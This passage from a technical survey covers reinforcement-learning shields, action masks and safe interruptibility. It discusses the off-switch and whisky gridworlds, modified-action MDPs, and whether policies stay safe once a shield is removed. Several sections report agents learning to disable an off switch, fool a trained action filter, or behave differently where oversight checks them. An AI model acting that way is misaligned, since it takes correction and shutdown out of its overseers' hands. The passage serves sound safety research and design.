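Whether the learner takes overrides into account depends mainly on what its learning rule assumes about later actions. Q-learning trained on executed actions ignores overrides. A policy-gradient method takes them into account, so if its actions can affect the shield, it may learn to disable it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this question as a problem of human control. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, an operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator never meant to change its task.

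Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as a feature of the environment. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns to act as would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa, a related method that estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, does not.

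The counterexample has a discount factor of 0.5. Action a earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, and action b earns 0.9, for a total of 1.8. But a leads to a second state, where an interrupted agent earns 0 for a step. If interruptions there succeed at least half the time, a is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to choose b and stay out of the second state. Q-learning learns to choose a.

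The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, so the stop button must sometimes fail. Under one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, with its constant set to 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A shield that blocks every unsafe action does not meet the requirement for Q-learning.

### The policy as written and the policy as executed

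Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea to other kinds of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a|π, s) = the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the policy is π

π is the virtual policy, and the resulting distribution of executed actions is the empirical policy. For an action mask, the empirical policy is π/Z. A function that maps the virtual policy to the empirical policy can also describe a shield, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole network before letting it act.

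Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that overrides can create. An adversarial state incentive gives the learner a reason to steer towards states where overrides restrict it less, for example by disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive gives it a reason to change its policy to avoid an immediate override. The second can be harmless, as when a robot proposes a safe speed to avoid a correction. But they also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a trained action filter.

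They identify these incentives with influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a decision problem. *Discovering Agents* (2022) warns that such diagrams can mislead when one part of the system adapts to another, as a shield would if engineers kept revising it in response to the agent. It also redraws the MAMDP diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the override before choosing an action.

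### Four learning objectives

In an ordinary MDP, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies once something modifies the actions.

- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest return, overrides included. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep the best, work this way.
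- **Bellman optimality** is the objective of Q-learning. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the agent will be allowed to take it.
- **The virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with one sampled from the policy as written. This gives Virtual Sarsa, which is essentially the safely interruptible version of Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong proposed.
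- **The empirical policy value** uses the next action that the environment actually receives. This gives Empirical Sarsa.

In a made-up example, a delivery robot first chooses between a footpath, which gives a reward of 3, and a street. On the street it can drive fast for 10, drive slowly for 4, or stop for 0. A supervisor replaces "fast" with "stop" 95% of the time, so proposing "fast" earns 0.5 on average.

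| Algorithm | Route | Proposal on the street | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Street | Slow | 4 |
| Q-learning | Street | Fast | 0.5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Street | Fast | 0.5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Footpath | Fast | 3 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn that driving fast earns 10 when it happens and plan as if it will always happen, so they find the best policy for a world without the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa also gives "fast" a value of 10, so it would also propose driving fast on the street. But at the starting point, it values the street using the actions actually executed there, which earn only 0.5. It therefore accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action it is currently choosing.

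Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to these solutions when the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair and executes every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because its equations sometimes have no solution. In their counterexample, the override applies only if the policy chooses one particular action with certainty. That action has the highest value unless the policy chooses it with certainty, in which case another action has a higher value, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

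### The off-switch and whisky tasks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small tasks that call for opposite responses to overrides. In both, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50.

In the off-switch task, the path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. It can take a detour over a button that disables the interruption, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

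Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. Without an interruption, the direct route earns 42 and the detour 38. Interruptions occur on half of the direct runs and lower the return to −100, so the direct route earns −29 on average. The direct route is better by 4 points if the learner ignores interruptions, but the detour is better by 67 if it accounts for them.

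In the whisky task, the agent can pick up a flask that gives a reward of 5 on its way to the goal. If it does, 90% of its actions become random, and it takes much longer to arrive. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the loss of control and avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on both tasks. To make the whisky task easier to learn, they shrank the grid and biased the random actions away from the goal. The table shows what the trained policies did.

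| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm got one task right and the other wrong. Each algorithm's reported final behavior was the same in every run, although Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies while training on the off-switch task. In another task, with simulated oversight, the reward-maximizing method learned to act differently where it was checked.

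A designer could get both tasks right by deciding which overrides count as part of the environment. If Q-learning recorded the action it proposed after drinking the whisky, it would treat the random movement as part of the environment and learn to avoid the flask. In the off-switch task, Q-learning would still record the executed action. Langlois and Everitt describe this option but do not test it. It works only if the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, because a supervisor who reacts to the rest of the policy can't be modeled as a fixed part of the environment.

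A good score on the off-switch task doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to interruptions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of these tasks to four language models without training them first. All four did well on the whisky task. On the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, about the maximum, but it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

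### Why the on-policy and off-policy labels do not settle it

Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Rainbow, an off-policy extension of deep Q-learning, ignored the off switch and drank the whisky. When they gave it an on-policy Sarsa update, it avoided the whisky.

Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to this explanation. It is on-policy, yet it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they respond to overrides, each in a different way. An on-policy method evaluates actions from its current policy, but once something modifies those actions, "the current policy" can mean either the virtual policy or the empirical one.

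In Leike and colleagues' experiments, whether Rainbow took overrides into account depended on which action was recorded and how many steps each update covered. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after they changed the program to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also had to restrict Rainbow to one-step updates. With three-step updates, which add up three observed rewards before using an estimate, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky because those rewards already include the effects of the random actions.

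### Where policy gradients fit

Langlois and Everitt do not analyse the policy-gradient objective, but their scheme can be extended to it by derivation. If a shield's replacement depends only on the state and the proposed action, a program that records proposals follows the gradient of the return with the shield on, as shown earlier. This is the reward-maximisation objective, so the method has both incentives. In the street example, it learns that proposing "fast" earns 0.5 and "slow" earns 4, so it drives slowly. The same applies to a correctly masked policy, which learns to avoid states where the mask removes its best options.

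Recording executed actions leads to a different objective, close to that of Empirical Sarsa. Suppose the robot proposes "fast" 95% of the time and "slow" 5%, so its average return on the street is 0.675. With that as the baseline, the average updates to the logits are:

| Recorded action | Fast | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.17 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Executed | +0.44 | +0.17 | −0.61 |

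When the robot learns from the executed record, "fast" gets credit for the rare occasions when it gets through, and the overrides count against "stop". If the robot never proposes "stop", this update favors "fast" whenever the probability of "fast" is already above 87%, and "slow" below that. A robot that starts above the threshold therefore ends up always proposing "fast". The street is then worth only 0.5, so the robot learns to take the footpath.

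However, changing which action is recorded doesn't make a policy gradient ignore the off switch. The agent decides whether to walk over the button before any override happens, so the proposed and executed actions are the same at that point. The return that follows includes the effect of any later interruption, so the update favors pressing the button whichever action is recorded. This is consistent with Leike and colleagues' experiment, in which A2C learned to disable the interruption. They did not test A2C on the whisky task because the whisky raises a random-exploration setting that A2C doesn't have.

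Off-policy actor-critic methods such as SAC and TD3 can instead ignore overrides. This happens if the critic learns from executed actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises, but assumes that the shield won't override the policy's next action. The method then has the same form as Virtual Sarsa.

The appendix to Langlois and Everitt's paper contains one direct test of a policy gradient. The agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favors whichever actions the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, split its choices about evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54.

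REINFORCE therefore did not maximise reward here, and Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behavior to future work. The result doesn't contradict the derivation for shields, because the modification in this task depends on all three probabilities and there is no single proposed action to record. Computing the correct gradient would require differentiating the logarithm of the empirical policy, as a masked program does with π/Z.

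### Is it better to ignore overrides or adapt to them?

A learner that ignores overrides has no reason to resist them. It may also make it easier to notice mistakes in the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that such learners may be preferable when the reward is faulty, because they openly attempt the behavior that the reward wrongly encourages.

However, such a learner never learns to avoid overrides. On the street, Q-learning keeps proposing "fast", and the supervisor keeps stopping it. The learner can learn that an unsafe action is harmful in itself only if the shield sometimes lets that action through.

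Adapting to overrides is usually better when the shield is software that the agent's actions cannot affect. The agent can then reduce overrides only by proposing allowed actions or by going where fewer overrides are necessary. Adapting is riskier when the agent can block a sensor, influence the operator or reach the off switch. An override penalty adds to that risk, because the agent could avoid the penalty by disabling the shield.

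It isn't clear how to make a policy gradient ignore interruptions. Leike and colleagues state that policy gradients are not safely interruptible but that a simple modification can sometimes fix this. They cite Orseau and Armstrong, who say only that it is unclear whether policy-search methods can easily be made safe. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue the episode in simulation after an interruption, so that the learner receives the return it would otherwise have earned. This requires a simulator that is accurate in the situations where the operator had to step in.

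Discarding the interrupted data is simpler, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if operators step in only when a route is going badly, the remaining episodes make that route look better than it is.

Discarding data can nevertheless help when there are several learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, except when the car behind is too close. The rear car can then learn to follow dangerously closely, because this keeps the passenger from braking. Q-learning does not prevent this when each car's learner sees only its own actions, because interrupting one car changes the other's environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding interrupted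 experiences solves the problem for such learners if they can detect the interruptions.

A designer can also keep a reward-maximising method and change the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to collect coins in gridworlds. Their reward encourages the agent to make every possible episode length equally likely, while collecting as many coins as it can for each length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures. This reward removes the incentive to prolong an episode, but the agent could still have a reason to avoid a shield that replaces one action and lets the episode continue, because that shield does not change the episode's length.

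## Does the policy stay safe once the mask or shield is removed?

A policy usually doesn't stay safe once the mask or shield is removed, unless training gives it an incentive to avoid the blocked actions. The mask or shield prevents mistakes, so the policy can earn a high return without learning to avoid them. In tests that froze the policy and removed the mask or shield, invalid and unsafe actions usually came back. The best results came from methods that withdrew the shield gradually while training continued, or that ended the learner's episode whenever the shield overrode an action.

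Designers have practical reasons to remove a mask or shield. A simulator can list the valid actions exactly, but a physical robot may have no such list. A shield may need more computing time than the robot has between decisions, or be too cautious to be useful.

### Why a protected policy can be unsafe on its own

A correct masked update doesn't directly change a forbidden action's logit. The delivery robot from the first section starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40 for its four speeds, and the fastest is forbidden. Suppose masked training raises the probability of speed 2 to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 each for speeds 0 and 1. If each logit is a free parameter, the changes to the three permitted logits add up to zero, and the forbidden speed's logit doesn't change. If the mask were then removed, the robot would choose the forbidden speed with probability 0.11.

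That is lower than the original 0.40 only because the robot came to favor speed 2 more strongly. It learned nothing about speed 3. If the three safe speeds had been equally good, the average update would have been zero and the probability would have stayed at 0.40.

Shared weights in a neural network can also raise or lower a forbidden action's logit. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their masked agents gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, compared with 0.023 for a uniformly random policy. The agents had learned that descending is useful on a ladder, but not that it requires one. The network's internal features were also very similar in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't, with a correlation of about 0.8 or higher.

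A post-posed shield creates a similar problem even when the program records every proposal correctly. In the earlier example where the shield replaces unsafe action c with the best action b, a policy that always proposes c earns the maximum return. Without the shield, that policy takes an unsafe action at the first step.

The agent has also never seen the states that follow a mistake. If a shield always stops a robot two metres from a wall, the robot has never been half a metre away. The network still outputs action probabilities there, but training has never corrected them, so one error can lead to others.

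Small error rates add up over an episode. If a policy has an independent probability q of taking an unsafe action at each step, the chance of at least one unsafe action in T steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. Over 100 steps, that chance is about 63% when q is 1% and about 10% when q is 0.1%. Keeping it below 1% over the same 100 steps requires a q of about 0.01%.

Choosing the most probable action instead of sampling removes some of this risk. The robot above, for example, would always drive at speed 2. But this doesn't help in a state where the forbidden action has the highest logit, and masked training does nothing to prevent this.

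### What happens when a mask is removed

In the microRTS harvesting task, Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and evaluated them without it. The table shows the results over the last ten episodes. A unit choice is invalid if the chosen cell has no usable unit or holds someone else's unit. The last two columns assume that episodes ran for the full 200 steps.

| Map | Return, masked | Return, mask removed | Invalid unit choices per episode | Valid choices | Valid choices, random policy |
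|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 | 17% | 0.78% |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 | 25% | 0.35% |

Without the mask, the agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return. On the three larger maps they did far better than agents trained with an invalid-action penalty, but on the smallest map the best penalised agent did better. Return in the unmasked evaluations passed 40 on the two smaller maps, but only after 76% and 94% of training.

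The agents chose valid units more often than the direct updates can explain. On the largest map, the mask usually permits two of 576 cells. Suppose all the logits start equal, the forbidden ones never move, and the masked policy becomes 99% certain of one permitted cell. Without the mask, it would pick a permitted cell only 1.7% of the time. The trained agents did so about 25% of the time, so their shared layers must have learned something about where the usable units were. The same kind of drift that harmed the Craftax agents helped here.

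Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop in Craftax. Their largest masked agent earned 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without access to it. They attribute the difference to the loss of the mask, but it may instead come from a faulty substitute mask. The −0.9 was measured with masks predicted by a classifier, and in the appendix they explain the score by the agent's lack of a classification head. The agent may therefore have used the output of a missing or untrained classifier as its mask, which could be worse than no mask.

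The scores suggest this. An agent loses 0.1 for each lost health point, so it scores −0.9 if it loses nine health points and achieves nothing. All three network types scored −0.9 or −0.8 in both versions of Craftax, with almost no variation between seeds. An agent with no mask would waste many steps and might walk into lava, which the mask also prevents, but it should still sometimes take the useful actions it had learned. In the MiniHack corridor task, the same test reduced returns from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. These tests are weak evidence about what removing the mask does until somebody repeats them with the mask simply switched off. The probabilities for "descend" are better evidence, because they come from the policy itself.

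### What happens when a shield is removed

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested removing the shield in a two-player version of Snake. At each crossing, the shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within a limited number of steps, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. It then blocks the corridors whose risk is above a threshold.

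The learner used deep Q-learning, so the results don't come from a policy-gradient method. In two training conditions, the shield was "informed", meaning that whenever the agent reached a state with blocked actions, it received a reward of −100 for each blocked action. Losing a game also gave a reward of −100. The table shows the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to win by cutting off its opponent. Each figure comes from 1,000 games after 270,000 training steps.

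| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 39.1 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 60.3 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 45.1 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won 43 fewer games, and the other three won between 143 and 208 fewer. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without the shield. In these games, the agents trained with a shield, even those that received the penalties, had more collisions than the agent trained without one.

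In the same comparison with a more conservative agent, which got most of its reward from eating apples, training without a shield again led to the fewest collisions when no shield was active. The informed shield with the 1% threshold reduced collisions considerably compared with the other two shields, but the informed shield with the 50% threshold did not.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties taught the agent less because they applied to actions that could lead to a crash later, rather than to the crash itself. The fixed size of the penalty may also have contributed, because it gave the agent no way to learn which blocked actions were the most dangerous. With the 1% threshold, an action with a 2% risk of collision received the same −100 as one certain to end in a crash, although the risk of losing lowered its expected reward by only about 2.

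The evaluation is large enough to keep sampling error to at most about 1.5 percentage points. But the results include no spread between training runs, so it is unclear how much the differences would vary if the agents were retrained.

A second study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), reached a more favorable conclusion. It used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent must reach a goal without meeting patrolling robots, and in another it must cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield is preemptive, giving the agent a list of safe actions through a masking function. The agent learned with REINFORCE, so these results do come from a policy-gradient method.

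Carr and colleagues trained the agents for 5,000 episodes. In the removal experiments, they kept the shield on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or withdrew it gradually. The table shows the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
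| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Both kinds of removal led to fewer violations and higher rewards than training without a shield. With gradual removal, the reward stayed close to that of an agent whose shield was never removed.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The studies differ in what they measured and in whether the agent kept learning.

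| Test | Device removed | Learning after removal | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ontañón, microRTS | Mask | No | Return, invalid choices | Much of the return remained, but many choices were invalid |
| Könighofer and colleagues, Snake | Shield | No | Wins, reward, collisions | Less safe than training without a shield |
| Carr and colleagues, grid tasks | Shield | Yes | Reward, violations | Safer than training without a shield |

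The microRTS result looks good mainly because mistakes do little harm there. An invalid choice wastes a step, and the agent can try again. On the largest map, the agent kept 43% of its return after the mask was removed, even though about three quarters of its choices were invalid. If each of those choices had damaged a machine, the same policy would have been useless. The return after a mask or shield is removed is therefore evidence about safety only if violations lower it substantially.

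This doesn't explain the difference between the two shield studies, because both counted violations. It probably matters more that Carr and colleagues' agents kept training after the shield was removed and received negative rewards for unsafe actions, while Könighofer and colleagues tested frozen policies. The sudden-removal figures support this. If all 1,867 violations came in the 4,000 episodes after the shield was gone, the agents broke a safety rule in about 47% of those episodes. They were far from safe at that stage and became safer later.

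The unshielded baseline agents also differed in quality. In Snake, the unshielded agent won 87% of its games. In the grid tasks, rewards were so rare that unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. In one task they learned to hide in a corner, which earned about −100, while the best policy earned 991. In another, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded random policy reached the goal after about 47. The shield helped agents in these grid tasks find the goal, and they could still find it after the shield was removed.

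Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and the two used different algorithms, but their results are compatible. An agent can learn the task faster by training behind a shield, but it then needs more training to learn the safety rules for itself.

### Learning to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose training a validity classifier alongside the policy, so that a learned mask can take over when the true one is unavailable. They add a small output for each action to the policy network. Each output estimates the probability that its action is valid in the current state, and training compares these estimates with the true mask. The combined loss is

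L = L_PPO + λ L_classifier

with λ = 10 in the main experiments. Since the classifier shares its hidden layers with the policy, its errors also teach those layers to distinguish valid from invalid states. During deployment, the program allows every action whose estimated probability of being valid exceeds 0.5.

Most actions in Craftax are invalid in most states, so a classifier can be accurate overall while missing the few valid actions the agent needs. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore give more weight to errors that would change the policy. The weight for an action is its probability under the policy, multiplied by how much its log-probability differs between the true and predicted masks. They call this KL-balanced loss and compare it with focal loss, a standard method that gives more weight to examples the classifier predicts poorly.

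The table shows average returns in Craftax. The three right-hand columns are for agents trained with both the true mask and a classifier.

| Network | Trained without a mask | KL-balanced, true mask | KL-balanced, predicted mask | Focal loss, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

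Agents trained with KL-balanced loss did about as well under a predicted mask as agents that had never had a mask. Zabounidis and colleagues put the drop for the largest network at 2%, comparing its score of 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9. The network trained with KL-balanced loss scored 48.8 under the true mask, so switching to the predicted mask lowered its score by 11%.

With the classifier, a policy trained with a mask can be used without the true mask, but in this game the final policy is no better than one trained without a mask from the start. In an appendix ablation, agents trained without a mask but with a classifier caught up with the masked agents after about 400 million frames, and masked training did not produce a better classifier. The main benefit of masked training is faster early learning, because it avoids valid action suppression.

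The classifier is also less reliable than its 99% accuracy suggests. Each state has 43 actions, so if errors are independent, about 35% of states have at least one wrong entry in the mask. The agent can tolerate this in Craftax, where a wrongly permitted action usually wastes a step, but a robot that must avoid unsafe actions may not be able to.

The KL-balanced weights could make this worse in a safety application because they depend on how likely the policy is to choose an action, not on how much harm the action would do. An error about a disastrous action that the policy rarely chooses would therefore get little weight. A designer could multiply each weight by an estimate of the harm, though Zabounidis and colleagues did not test this. They also had exact validity labels throughout training, and they expect noisy labels to make the classifier worse.

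The method replaces the mask with a predicted approximation rather than removing it. One practical advantage is that engineers can inspect the predicted mask and correct particular mistakes before or during deployment.

### Withdrawing the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues withdraw the shield by applying it with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 during training. When the shield is off, the agent can take unsafe actions it could not try before and learn directly from the negative rewards that follow. The shield still prevents most accidents.

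The policy gradient can remain correct during this process. With a preemptive shield, the agent chooses from only the safe actions at some steps and from all actions at others. This is a case of the randomly varying action sets that Chandak and colleagues studied, and their result applies if p does not depend on the policy's parameters. The program has to record whether the shield was active at each step and apply the mask in the update only for the steps where it was. Otherwise, the update would contain the naive-masking mistake or its reverse.

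The risk at each step is the probability that the shield is off times the probability that the policy then picks an unsafe action:

risk = (1 − p)(1 − Z)

where Z is again the valid mass. If the policy would choose an unsafe action 20% of the time, applying the shield 95% of the time keeps the risk at 1% per step. Once the policy's own rate has fallen to 2%, the designer can lower p to 0.5 without increasing the risk. A schedule based on measured values of Z might therefore be safer than one fixed in advance, since it would slow down if the policy were not learning. Carr and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

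In their results, gradual removal led to 27 violations during training, compared with 1,867 for sudden removal. Part of that difference arises because the shield was still active for some of the time during gradual removal. The comparison after training is fairer, with 5 violations for gradual removal and 502 for sudden removal.

Two details limit what we can conclude from these experiments. When Carr and colleagues removed the shield, the agents kept a state estimator, a program that uses a partial model of the environment to list the states the agent could be in. The agents therefore still had some of the knowledge the shield relied on. The tasks were also small, with between 37 and about 6,000 states, so an agent could practise in most of the relevant situations before training ended.

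Gradual withdrawal also requires some real violations, because the agent learns from them. These violations are acceptable in a simulator, or when an overly strict shield forbids some states that Carr and colleagues call "unfortunate but not safety-critical". Gradual withdrawal is a poor choice for a physical system where one violation could injure someone.

### Ending the learner's episode at each override

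A designer can also prevent the policy from benefiting from the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with an algorithm called SAILR. When the policy proposes too risky an action, a backup policy takes control and brings the agent to safety, but the learner's data shows the episode ending at the override with a reward of −1. The policy never receives the reward the backup earns, so relying on an override always lowers its return.

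This is stronger than an ordinary override penalty. If the episode continues after an override, a policy may learn to trigger the shield despite the penalty, because the shield's substitute action can lead to a high reward later. SAILR ends the episode at an override, so the policy also loses any reward from the remaining steps.

#### When the backup steps in

SAILR compares the risk of each proposal with the risk of using the backup. Let Q̄(s, a) be an estimate of the probability that the agent ends up in an unsafe state if it takes action a in state s and the backup controls it from then on. Later failures count for less because of the discount factor γ. Let Q̄(s, μ) be the same estimate if the backup μ chooses the first action too. The backup steps in if

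Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold chosen by the designer. This difference is a kind of advantage, which gives the method its name. If a robot is already skidding and the backup would crash 90% of the time, a proposal with the same 90% risk has a difference of zero. The rule lets the policy act, because the backup could not do any better. A rule based on absolute risk would override every action in that state for no benefit.

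#### The guarantee after removal

Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on how often the trained policy fails when it runs without the backup. Suppose the policy's return in the modified problem is within ε of the best possible. Then

discounted failure probability ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε

The first term is the estimated risk of using the backup from the start. The number σ measures how overoptimistic the risk estimates may be, and it is zero if they are conservative.

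The last term comes from comparing a policy that sometimes triggers the backup with one that chooses an allowed action at those moments instead. The second policy avoids the reward of −1, and it cannot lose anything afterwards because all other rewards are zero or positive. A policy that triggers the backup with discounted probability P is therefore at least P worse than the best policy, so a policy within ε of the best triggers the backup with discounted probability at most ε. Until a policy triggers the backup, it behaves exactly as it would with the backup in place.

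This argument works only if every state where the rule blocks an action also has at least one allowed action. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property "partial". Their rule guarantees this property when η is zero or more and the backup uses only actions that the policy can also take.

The trained policy's return is also at most 2P*/(1 − γ) + ε below the best policy's, where P* is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the backup. An over-cautious rule still lowers the return after it is removed, because the policy has learned to avoid everything the rule blocked.

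#### How strong the guarantee is

The safety bound is hard to use in practice. Suppose the backup fails 1% of the time, σ and η are zero, and ε is 0.02. The policy then fails at most 3% of the time, which is a useful guarantee. But this requires training to come within 0.02 of the best return, when returns can be as high as 100 (with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1). PPO provides no way to verify that training has come this close. If ε is above 1, the bound on the failure rate exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

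The threshold η matters even more. The bound divides η by 1 − γ, so η = 0.05 adds 5 to the bound, even though the probability being bounded cannot exceed 1. To add only one percentage point, η would have to be 0.0001.

A larger penalty would shrink the ε term in the safety bound, because Wagener and colleagues' more general result divides ε by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 10, an ε of 0.02 would become 0.002. The bound on lost return would rise only slightly, from 101P* + ε (which is tighter than the simplified 2P*/(1 − γ)) to 110P* + ε. However, a larger penalty could also make it harder for training to reach a small ε.

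Discounting weakens the guarantee for long deployments. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts only 0.7% as much as one at the start. A policy could satisfy the bound and still fail regularly after several hundred steps.

#### The experiments

Wagener and colleagues also tested the policies without intervention, which makes the guarantee easier to trust. They trained the policies with PPO on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point robot earns reward for driving fast around a circle but has to stay within an area smaller than the circle. In the second, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah earns reward for running but has to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They used ten random seeds for the first task and eight for the second.

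On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR were safer and had higher returns than the comparison methods. Those methods included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit at each update. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had about the same return as CPO after training and far fewer violations during training.

In the half-cheetah task, a simple shield predicted the height of the body part after the next action and intervened if that height was out of range. It prevented all violations during training, but the resulting policy was "consistently unsafe in deployment". Shields that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

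Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule failed because its set of blocked actions was not partial. Once the body is moving too fast, every action may take it out of range, and the rule then blocks them all. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then leads to a state where every action is blocked, while a safe gait earns 0.05 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the fast gait has a discounted return of 8.7 after the penalty of 1, compared with 5 for the safe gait. The policy therefore learns the fast gait and relies on the intervention to end it, so the robot breaks the height limit once the intervention is removed.

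A designer who plans to remove a shield should therefore check that the shield steps in early enough for the agent to have a safe alternative. Counting violations during training won't show whether it does.

### Keeping the shield

Könighofer and colleagues conclude from their Snake results that the shield has to stay on after training. Keeping it on had little downside in that game. With the shield on, every agent won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games, so the training method barely mattered.

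Theory also supports keeping the shield. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best return a safe policy can achieve, but their theorem guarantees safety only while the filter remains in place. In their task where a car drives to a goal, CPO earned a substantially lower return than the filtered policy after the same amount of training.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same assumption in their drone experiments. They warn that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but consider this harmless if the filter stays on. Penalizing the agent when the filter corrects its actions can reduce this dependence, but is not guaranteed to.

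The main drawback of a permanent shield is the computation it requires. In Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, while looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. Könighofer and colleagues can't guarantee a maximum time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the result. A permanent shield also needs working sensors and an accurate model for as long as the system runs.

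These can fail, so it is worth training a policy that is reasonably safe by itself even when nobody intends to remove the shield. If the shield is unavailable in one episode out of 100, and the policy breaks a safety rule in 20% of episodes without it, the overall violation rate is 0.2%. If the policy breaks a rule in only 0.1% of unshielded episodes, the overall rate falls to 0.001%.

The share of steps in which the shield intervenes gives a first indication of how the policy would perform without it. In the quadrotor benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, one penalised version of PPO reached an intervention rate of 1%. Even at that rate, at least one override in 100 steps would be more likely than not if overrides were independent. Shields are conservative, so not every override prevents an accident. However, the rate covers only the states that the shield lets the agent reach, and the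 policy may behave worse elsewhere.

A more direct test is to freeze the policy, switch off the shield in a simulator and count violations, as Könighofer and colleagues did. The test needs many episodes to detect rare failures. If a policy has no violations in 1,000 independent episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation.
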